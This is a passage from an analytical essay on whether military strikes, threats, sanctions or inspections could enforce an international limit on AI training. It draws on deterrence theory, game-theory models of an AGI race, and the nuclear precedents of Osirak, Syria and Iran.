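The problem gets worse when several governments can each act alone. Suppose that a strike would be a mistake, and that each of the nine nuclear-armed states has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one attacks is then 61%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act for everyone, the decision falls to whoever most favors acting. They suggest that each member should hold back unless others in the group agree.

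A supporter of force can also use this argument, because the same curse applies to building AI. If ten developers could each train a dangerous model, the most optimistic of them would decide for the rest of the world. Letting anyone start training but requiring everyone to agree before it is stopped would let the optimists decide every time.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks doing nothing is neutral. But it supports shared control over both decisions, not a right for each worried government to bomb on its own judgment. A coalition could require several governments with different interests to examine the evidence and agree before anyone attacked. Neither MAIM nor MIRI's draft requires this.

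## Would the threat of a strike be believed, and could a limit hold without it?

A coalition that had agreed to bomb a data center might never have to if the government training the model believed the threat and stopped. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of such threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). For a threat to work, the state making it must be able and willing to carry it out. The target must also understand the demand and believe it will be safe if it complies, since otherwise it has little reason to comply.

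### Threatening a nuclear power

The threat of a strike is most convincing against a country with little computing power to fall back on. If a nuclear-armed state that never accepted a limit started a training run above it, and had only one large cluster, several air forces could probably destroy that cluster. China and the United States would be much harder targets. Mazarr argues that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A government that lost its biggest site could also take chips that were serving customers and give them to its leading developer.

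A state's willingness to carry out its threat is harder to establish, because it is hard to believe that a government would start a nuclear war to stop a training run. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state threatens a smaller step, such as a conventional airstrike, after which neither side fully controls what happens. The target may doubt that anyone would start a nuclear war deliberately but still fear that the smaller step would lead to one.

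The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the 2025 Perry World House collection, compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. Suppose each side would lose 100 units in such a war. A coalition that expects to lose 10 if the training continues should accept up to a 10% chance of war to stop it. If the target expects to lose 20 by stopping, it should accept up to a 20% chance, and the coalition will give way first, even if it has the stronger air force.

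A coalition that was sure the training would kill everyone could accept a greater risk of war than almost any government would. One whose members thought the danger was perhaps 5%, and argued about it in public, would probably back down before a government that saw AI as its country's future. The target government also has to guess how frightened the coalition is, and may guess wrong.

The target must also believe that stopping will keep it safe. The political scientist Reid Pauly has described an "assurance dilemma" in coercion: preparations that make a threatened attack believable may also convince the target that the attack will come whatever it does. States enforcing a ban can offer some reassurance by shutting down their own large training runs and letting in inspectors. A state that wants to beat its rival to AGI can offer much less, because a rival that gives in will be weaker when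 it faces the next demand. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection, cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders who expected to lose the AI race decisively might feel much the same.

### Preventing a start and forcing a stop

Schelling used the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone do something, rather than deter them from acting. He thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence. A state can deter by announcing its line and waiting, which leaves the other side to make the dangerous move, but to compel, it has to set a deadline and act if the target misses it. The target of compellence must also give in publicly, whereas a government that never starts a project can say that it never wanted one.

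For AI training, it matters a great deal whether a threat is meant to prevent a run or to stop one already under way. A government can quietly drop its plan before anyone has built a cluster. Once the chips are running, it can defy the threat by doing nothing, and the model gets closer to completion every day while the coalition decides whether to attack. A demand to stop is also vague, so the coalition would have to say how long the halt should last, what should happen to the saved weights, and who would check.

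Fearon's example of North Korea suggests that compellence can fail badly even against a much weaker state. The United States has far more nuclear weapons, soldiers and money, but he sees no sign that these have helped it make the Kim regime stop developing nuclear weapons.

The target's threat to retaliate has a similar weakness. After a strike, a nuclear reply would not restore the data center, and it would invite the destruction of the target's country. Each side therefore has some reason to think the other is bluffing. This makes nuclear war after a strike less than certain, but it also tempts both governments to hold out, expecting the other to back down.

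### Yudkowsky's case for an early warning

In an addendum to his TIME article, Yudkowsky blamed both world wars on countries' failure to make clear beforehand what they would fight over. In his example of a Russian cluster, he worried most that Russia might think its promise of nuclear retaliation would protect the cluster, while the allies felt they had to bomb it anyway. He added that the allies should be explicit even if they were wrong about the danger, since Russia would need to know what they would do.

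The history only partly supports him. In 1914, German leaders hoped that Britain would stay out of a war with France, and the British foreign secretary did not clearly warn them otherwise until the end of July. Historians still disagree about whether an earlier warning would have stopped them.

The Second World War fits his claim poorly. Britain publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939. On August 22, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to Hitler that some people blamed the catastrophe of 1914 on Britain's failure to make its position clear, and that there would be no such misunderstanding this time. Germany invaded Poland ten days later. The commitment was very clear, but Britain and France had given way over Czechoslovakia the year before, and Hitler doubted that they would fight.

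A coalition's record of carrying out its threats would therefore matter at least as much as how it words them. Mueller writes that American and Russian leaders have made many threats over the past decade that they did not carry out. He thinks leaders can make a threat more credible by drawing explicit red lines or making public promises that would be embarrassing to abandon, but that they dislike doing either because they want to keep their options open.

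Yudkowsky has a strong case if the allies have truly decided to strike. A warning is then much better than a surprise, and an early one lets the target drop its plans without humiliation. But governments often do not know what they would do in a crisis until they are in it. If they announced a strike policy and then lost their nerve, every other developer would learn that the policy was empty. If they went through with it to protect their reputation, they might fight a war they no longer thought worthwhile.

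### How the target might understand the warning

A government that doubts that superintelligence is dangerous will look for another explanation for the threat of a strike, and the obvious one is that its rivals want to keep AI for themselves. Yudkowsky tried to prevent this by insisting that the United States make clear it was not seeking an advantage. Mueller warns that foreign audiences judge intentions mainly by actions and can nearly always find some that confirm their suspicions. A speech about humanity's common fate would therefore be unconvincing while American companies kept training. Closing American data centers before threatening Chinese ones would be convincing evidence, because a country seeking an advantage would lose so much by doing it.

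A government that believes the threat may comply, but it may also get ready to resist. Mueller's chapter is a fair guide to how, because he studied how the United States and China could discourage attacks on their own AI projects. He describes three approaches, which governments can combine:

- Protect the project by hiding, hardening or duplicating its facilities, or by attacking the enemy's weapons first.
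- Threaten to punish the attacker, as Hu Xijin wanted China to do.
- Reassure or reward the potential attacker, so that it prefers peace.

Some of these measures would undermine proposals for keeping a conflict small. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build large data centers far from cities, but Mueller notes that a state could make retaliation more credible by putting these data centers near civilians.

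Mueller assumes that AGI will not appear before the 2030s and will then take years to spread through economies and armed forces. He expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring large attacks on American or Chinese AI, but expects small attacks that a state could deny to be much harder to deter. A coalition could not deny an airstrike to enforce a treaty, because the strike would be meant to show that the coalition keeps its word. Such a strike is therefore the kind of attack that nuclear powers are best able to deter.

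He also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. He advises the United States not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, because a nervous rival might believe the exaggeration. Governments trying to justify a strike policy would be under pressure to exaggerate it.

### Would losing the race be so bad?

Fearon questions whether the stakes in an AGI race between states are high enough to justify such threats. He uses "AGI" to include superintelligence, but assumes that it will still be subject to the laws of physics and will lack information that nobody has collected. For example, no computer could predict a general's plan of attack if he chose it by tossing a coin in private.

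To escape nuclear retaliation, a country with AGI would have to destroy all of its enemy's weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defense. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. If it took 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of success, the attack would succeed only 37% of the time. The enemy could make it harder by using decoys or smuggling weapons into the attacker's country. Fearon also cites a colleague's suggestion that missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai if AI made them easy to find in the oceans.

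If he is right, a nuclear power that reaches AGI second will be poorer and less influential but still able to prevent a conquest. Neither Washington nor Beijing would then have much reason to risk war over who gets there first, and a threat to do so would be hard to believe.

Fearon's argument does not answer Yudkowsky, because Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that are themselves a threat to people. One of his asides comes close to Yudkowsky's position. He writes that if AGI could do anything physics allows, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it would make little sense, he argues, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He means this as a warning against unlimited speculation, but it also shows that the most extreme claims about AGI fit awkwardly with a plan to win the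 race.

### Two models of the race

Game theory can show how much depends on these beliefs. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two identical countries that each choose between careful and rushed development. The first to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives B, which is smaller. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one rushes, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either rushes, both lose c, the expected harm from a more dangerous AGI.

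Rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by rushing while its rival is careful. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, so this gain is 16. The table shows one country's payoffs for two values of c.

| Shared cost of rushing | What the rival does | Payoff from being careful | Payoff from rushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Is careful | 60 | 66 |
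| 10 | Rushes | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | Is careful | 60 | 46 |
| 30 | Rushes | 14 | 30 |

When c is 10, both countries rush and get 50 each, although they could have had 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, a country that trusts its rival to be careful does best by being careful too. But it will rush if it expects the rival to rush, so each country needs some way to convince the other that it will be careful.

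The one-round model has no punishment for rushing, but one is easy to add. When c is 10, a country gains 6 by breaking a mutual agreement to be careful, so an expected penalty of just over 6 would remove the temptation. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, the penalty must be just over 12. A trade embargo might be enough, and bombing would be excessive. If the winner's prize were 1,000 instead of 100, cheating would gain 186, and no ordinary sanction would be nearly large enough. Even a threat of war might not deter cheating if the target doubted that anyone would carry it out.

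Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gets a bleaker result from a similar starting point. In his basic game between the United States and China, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. The competition gets worse each time he adds AGI "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of a preemptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse of AI or AI with the wrong goals.

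These models do not show how large the risks and rewards are, and the RAND researchers do not claim they do. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which is doubtful for the United States and China. But both studies find that shared fear can make restraint rational, and Root's suggests that the option to strike makes the race less stable. Neither study gives much support to the idea that threats could replace that fear.

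### Enforcing a limit without bombs

Chip export controls are the most developed alternative. They kill nobody, the exporting government can reverse them, and they need the cooperation of only a few supplier countries. But they don't affect chips that a country already has, and they give it a reason to make its own. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese state media and commentators that more restrictions will only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. These commentators have an interest in saying so, but the incentive is real, and the controls will lose their power if China learns to make the chips itself. American controls also leave American companies free to train whatever they like, so export controls can enforce a common limit only if the exporters obey it too.

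Sanctions can cover a whole economy, and lifting them is a natural reward for compliance. In a well-known study, the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases, but the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 and accepted only five as successes. Large countries can also retaliate. China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). Sanctions would be more useful against a small country that wanted to train in defiance of both the United States and China, and they would need to start well before its computing cluster was ready.

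Unlike sanctions and strikes, mutual inspection addresses the fear that a rival is cheating. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even countries with good reasons to cooperate will need it, because each will rush if it thinks the other is rushing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House collection that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's other weapons, but inspectors of an AI model might have to see its algorithms, training data and military uses.

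This objection is serious for controls on what AI systems can do, but weaker for a limit on training compute, which inspectors could partly check from power use and the connections between chips. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by requiring different hardware. That could make the military competition less secretive, but it would not stop anyone from training a superintelligence for civilian customers.

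Reciprocal restraint means that each country holds back as long as the other does. In 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty or inspections. The United States later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised. Those weapons had also become a burden to both sides, whereas frontier AI makes money.

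Abraham and colleagues model this kind of restraint as a game that continues until somebody reaches AGI. If either country rushes once, both rush from then on. Suppose the earlier figures apply with c at 10, and that in each round without AGI a country earns 3 if both are careful, 2 if both rush, and 5 if it rushes alone. Restraint then holds if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but breaks down at 70%, because there will probably be no later rounds to punish cheating in. Such a promise is therefore weakest when AGI is closest, so governments would do better to use the early years to set up inspections.

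Governments can probably restrain their own companies when they want to. In 2026 the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. If the US and Chinese governments both feared superintelligence more than losing the race, inspections and the prospect of a renewed race might well be enough to hold them to a limit, and joint control of chip supplies would keep most outsiders within it. A threat of force would matter mainly for an outsider that already had the chips. If either government did not share the fear, sanctions would probably fail, and so would a threat to bomb its data centers.

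### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China discussed AI repeatedly in 2026 but did not agree on any limit that force or sanctions could uphold. After Trump and Xi met in May, China announced a dialogue on AI. The United States had issued no similar statement when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviewed the meeting in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

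Expectations for US-China cooperation on AI stayed low over the summer. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practices instead of anything like an arms-control deal, with no negotiation over export controls. The Washington Examiner quoted an analyst who thought the two countries would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. A treaty limiting training would require at least that agreement.

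In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as did Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The name makes the dialogue sound more ambitious than it was. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all of it, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese statement was nearly identical but used "AI".

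Wu reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An incident channel could still be useful, because a government that suspected a forbidden training run could use it to ask about the run before escalating and to state privately what it would not tolerate.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they discussed superintelligence without discussing what it meant, and that the United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports just before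 the meeting.

The most specific result was an agreement, described by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). If they keep to it, they can't make a threat credible by letting a computer launch the attack automatically, an extreme method that Mueller illustrates with the strategist Herman Kahn's imaginary doomsday machine. People in either government could still order a strike on a data center.

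## What happened after states bombed nuclear facilities?

No state has bombed a data center to stop a training run, so people on both sides argue from attacks on nuclear programs. Proponents have cited Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 and the campaign against Iran's nuclear program. Israel also destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007. Researchers know most about Osirak because they could interview Iraqi scientists and read captured documents after the 2003 invasion.

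### The raid on Osirak

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 but was considering nuclear weapons as early as 1971, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it a research reactor that was much less suitable for this purpose. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, still said publicly in 1975 that the purchase was the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

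Israel tried diplomacy and then sabotage to stop Iraq's Osirak reactor. In April 1979, Israeli agents set off explosions in France that damaged the reactor's core, and assassins, presumably Israeli, killed three scientists who worked on the project. When Prime Minister Menachem Begin proposed an airstrike in October 1980, his deputy and his chief of military intelligence questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. The strike went ahead on June 7, 1981, and eight Israeli jets destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back. The UN Security Council condemned the raid.

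### Would Iraq have had a bomb by 1990?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that without Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. This view is common. Israel National News quotes the Israeli analyst Ephraim Kam as saying that Iraq would probably have had a nuclear weapon by then, and that the weapon would probably have kept the United States from going to war in 1991.

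Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made differ enormously. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms, and using that little requires a sophisticated design that Iraq may not have been able to build.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| French officials | 4 kg | 15 months |
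| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid, 2004 | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

The Congressional Research Service was more skeptical than any of these, estimating that one bomb's worth would most likely take 10 to 30 years. But even by the CIA's estimate, Iraq would have had enough plutonium for a bomb by the late 1980s if the reactor had started up soon after 1981 and nobody had noticed what Iraq was doing with it. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether anyone would have noticed.

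Reiter thinks Iraq would have been caught if it had tried to make plutonium for a bomb at the Osirak reactor. Making enough for one bomb would have required moving heavy, radioactive uranium rods about 1,200 times, with French technicians at the reactor every day. It would also have used so much fuel that France would have known something was wrong and stopped supplying it. Defenders of the raid pointed out that Iraq had kept inspectors away for several months after an Iranian air attack in 1980. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

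Tamsett argues that the raid must have worked, because Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. He thinks it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved too difficult to produce. Reiter replies that in 1991 Iraqi scientists still had not solved several problems that they would have faced with either material, such as how to shape the explosives that set off the bomb.

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who had defected, gave Yudkowsky's date some support on CNN (2003). When the host suggested that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1991 if Israel had not attacked, Hamza said, "we were going to have one anyway, yes, by 1990." He may have meant that Iraq would have had a bomb by then without the raid, or that the raid made no difference to the plan. Reiter notes that if Hamza meant the first, a small team would have had to solve problems by 1990 that a far larger one had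 not solved by 1991. In the same interview, Hamza said that Israel had removed an immediate danger and created a much larger one.

Yudkowsky's "might well" is too strong. Without the raid, Iraq could have had a bomb by 1990, but only if it had deceived the French for years and designed the weapon faster than it actually did. A 2012 CNAS commentary estimated that the plutonium alone might have taken until well into the 1990s.

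### What Iraq did after the raid

In September 1981 Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

He took these figures from Hamza's CNN interview and Jafar's memoirs. Hamza is a poor witness. Saddam's son-in-law, who ran Iraq's weapons programs before he defected, called him a "professional liar", and a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza concluded he was exaggerating. Hamza also described both sums as investments rather than annual budgets, so the $10 billion may partly reflect how long the later program lasted. But other evidence supports a large expansion. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi scientist who says Hamza did little weapons work, also recalled that the program had "unlimited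 resources" after the attack.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid on Osirak led Iraq to start a secret weapons program. Until then, she writes, Iraq's efforts had been "directionless and disorganized". Three months after the raid, the program had its own organization, staff and money and a clear order from Saddam, according to an article of hers quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike Against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2011).

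She also credits the raid with pushing Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Bad management slowed the program further. Even so, she concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years after the raid. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and plans for 1,000 more, which Jafar expected to have ready by 1993 or 1994.

Inspectors missed most of this. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that Iraq could learn to deceive them, and the KGB taught Iraqi engineers to disguise and disperse buildings. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) describes a declassified assessment in which US State Department analysts predicted years of evasion and said the raid might have done more harm than good.

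Iraq also still had about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium after the raid, which France had delivered as reactor fuel in 1980. After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash program to turn the uranium into a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted that work, but American bombers missed large parts of the enrichment program because they didn't know where to look. Inspectors with the authority to destroy equipment eliminated what remained.

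The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* points out that the raid achieved Israel's stated aim of destroying the reactor before it started up. The raid's defenders can also argue that a delay was enough, since the Gulf War ended Iraq's program before it produced a bomb. But Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait and lose. Had he not invaded, the program that the raid helped create might have produced a weapon by the mid-1990s.

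### The Syrian reactor

The 2007 strike is a better example for people who favor force. Israel had obtained photographs of a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, that contained a nearly finished reactor of North Korean design. Syria had not declared the reactor to the IAEA. George W. Bush later wrote that he had declined to bomb it himself because American intelligence agencies, though confident that it was a reactor, had little confidence that Syria had a weapons program. The agencies had found no plant for extracting plutonium.

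Israeli jets destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria on September 6, 2007. Syria cleared away the ruins, put up a new building on the site and denied that there had ever been a reactor. It let inspectors visit once, in 2008, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. Syria did not retaliate, partly because Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018, which let President Bashar al-Assad pretend that nothing important had happened.

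Chellaney (2025) argues in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* that the strike on Syria's reactor delayed the country's nuclear ambitions without ending them. That may be right, but Syria is not known to have built another reactor, and a civil war began there in 2011. The Arms Control Association is generally skeptical that strikes end nuclear programs, but it treats Syria as the exception because a strike can end a program if the country lacks the scientists to rebuild.

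A coalition enforcing a limit on AI training could bomb a facility, as states have bombed nuclear facilities, but it probably could not stay silent about the attack. It would want other developers to know why it had attacked, and an announcement would make it harder for the target's leaders not to respond.

### Iran's enrichment plants

Iran had a much more advanced program than Iraq or Syria. The IAEA calculated that by June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90%. By the agency's standard, Iran had enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the uranium further. Iran denied wanting a bomb, and the American director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Israel said Iran was getting too close to having one.

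Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, and the United States joined in nine days later. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after 12 days.

The day before the bombing, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on June 13, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They still have not seen it and do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains uranium.

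Inspections partly recovered at first. In November, the IAEA (2025) said its staff had returned to many of the undamaged sites. A second, wider war began on February 28, 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again. Iran responded by attacking several countries in the region, and the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5d* (2026) condemned those attacks. The Iranian drones that damaged Amazon's data centers on March 1 were part of this war.

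By September 2026, Iran was giving the IAEA no information about any of its declared facilities, according to a statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, UK government, 2026). That month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported on November 13 that inspectors got into the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in September, but nowhere else.

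The IAEA cannot establish how much of the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium is left, what form it is in or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). It may lie under rubble, or Iran may have moved it. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad as part of any deal with the United States.

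The two sides blame each other for the lack of inspections. On November 19 the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA replied that the accusation reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran is still bound by its inspection agreement despite the bombing, but inspectors had regular access to the enrichment plants until the bombing began and have had none since.

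The strikes probably set Iran's nuclear program back a long way, since Iran lost the plants at the center of it and there is no public evidence that it has built a bomb. But the strikes also caused the IAEA to lose track of the material most useful for making one. In 2012 the Arms Control Association warned that anyone who bombed Iran would have to get inspectors in afterward or be ready to attack again, perhaps several times, and the second war began less than nine months after the first strikes.

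### How far the cases carry over to AI

None of the three countries had nuclear weapons, so the attackers did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. States have tended to avoid riskier targets. The United States decided against attacking China's nuclear program in the 1960s, and Braut-Hegghammer observes in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that states have mostly struck enemies who were still far from a bomb. Because the record is mostly of attacks that looked fairly safe beforehand, it is weak evidence of what would happen if someone bombed a data center in China or the United States.

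Iraq, Syria and Iran had all signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed it, and all three built nuclear weapons without anyone bombing their facilities to stop them. Osirak is therefore an odd precedent for attacking a country that refuses to join an agreement, because Israel, the attacker, was the one that had refused. A participant in the forum discussion *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought Israel had been right to attack, but noted that governments never agreed to bomb anyone suspected of having a reactor and that nuclear weapons spread less than many experts had feared.

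A single AI data center is probably easier to replace than a reactor or an enrichment plant, because factories make millions of AI chips a year. Iraq could not replace Osirak once France declined to rebuild it, and Syria had depended on North Korea for its reactor. The difference would shrink if a treaty had already cut off the target's chip supply, which would leave a small country with one imported cluster in roughly Syria's position.

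Iraq kept its French uranium and its scientists after its reactor was bombed, and Iran may well have kept its stockpile. An AI developer would similarly keep its researchers and its saved weights, which are far easier to copy and move than uranium. Iraq had to switch to a slower method after the 1981 bombing, but AI developers can expect better methods to make a second attempt cheaper than the first.

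Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target country's program is. A country just starting out may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want the weapon. If this holds for AI, strikes would work best against countries with little AI industry and worst against the United States and China, which are the most likely to build superintelligence. She offers this only as a plausible hypothesis, and in 2011 she could find just three attacks limited to nuclear facilities, one of them a wartime raid in Norway. Attacks on Iran since then add one or two more, depending on how one counts the 2026 war.

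There are too few cases to show how often strikes succeed, especially since experts still disagree about Osirak after more than 40 years. The cases are more useful as evidence of what an attacker has to plan for. When advocates of bombing Iran said that it would buy time, Braut-Hegghammer asked, "time to do what?" In Iraq, the later choices were more bombing, containment and regime change, and she thinks all three went badly. A coalition that bombed a training run would also need to decide what to do next before the developer resumed training, possibly within weeks rather than years.

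## Would strike threats push AI work into hiding and weaken inspection?

A developer that resumed training after a strike would probably look for a safer site, and a government that expected a strike might move its chips beforehand. Iraq moved its nuclear program into secret buildings after the 1981 strike, and inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the 2025 strikes. If threats against data centers had the same effect, they would weaken inspection, the main alternative to force, because inspectors can check only the chips they know about.

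### How a frightened government might respond

A government that expected an attack could hide, harden or duplicate its AI facilities, which are among the protective measures in Mueller's chapter of the Perry World House collection. These are options rather than announced plans, and most are expensive. The government would have to pay for them before knowing whether anyone will attack, and an attacker could still target whatever is left unprotected.

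| Response | What it costs the owner | What a rival might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding sites | Secrecy slows building and hiring | The owner is breaking a limit |
| Spreading the work over many sites | More sites to build and connect | Nobody outside can say which sites matter |
| Burying or armoring sites | Years of delay and a much higher price | The owner means to carry on through an attack |
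| Defending sites against missiles and drones | Weapons that the armed forces want elsewhere | The project is military |
| Mixing training with civilian services | Little, because companies already do it | Any attack would also hurt ordinary businesses |

These measures all make sense as self-protection, but they also give a rival some reason to worry. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. The rival cannot tell whether the owner of an armored data center fears an attack or is preparing to finish a superintelligence despite one. Hendrycks and colleagues think that even rumors of fortification could cause alarm, so they want states to agree formally not to fortify.

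More suspicion does not necessarily make a strike more likely, because hiding also makes a strike harder to carry out. As in the earlier comparison with nuclear war, a strike makes sense only if p × s exceeds the expected harm from the war it might start. Here p is the rival's estimate of the danger, and s is the chance that a strike removes it. If there is a 10% chance of a nuclear war half as bad as the catastrophe, the expected harm is 5% of the catastrophe's harm. The other figures below are invented to show the pattern.

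| Stage | p | s | p × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sites are visible and the project looks ordinary | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| The owner starts moving chips underground | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| The move is complete | 20% | 10% | 2% |

In this example, a strike is worthwhile only while a government is moving its chips into hiding, when the rival has become suspicious but still knows where to aim. A government that starts hiding its chips because it fears an attack may therefore bring the attack forward. If it finishes hiding them, a limited strike becomes pointless, and a rival that was still frightened would have to fight a much larger war, attacking power stations, chip factories or the country's leaders.

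### What hiding would cost

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody could bury a frontier project in practice. They estimate that an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and they expect cooling to be a serious engineering problem. Rivals could also sabotage it during the long construction. Hendrycks and colleagues have a stake in this conclusion because MAIM depends on projects staying vulnerable, but the pace of the industry supports them. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If the record size for a single site kept doubling every seven months, a site finished four years late would be more than a hundred times too small to compete.

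A government that cared more about secrecy than competition might still try to hide its AI work. Intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that such centers are technically possible but uneconomic, so they would make sense only for an owner whose main aim was concealment.

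Spreading a training run over distant sites is more realistic. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a dozen sites, thousands of kilometers apart, could share a run that drew 10 gigawatts, about eight times as much power as Colossus 2. It predicts that developers will build larger single sites first, but that forecast is about companies looking for electricity. A government that feared airstrikes might spread its chips out sooner.

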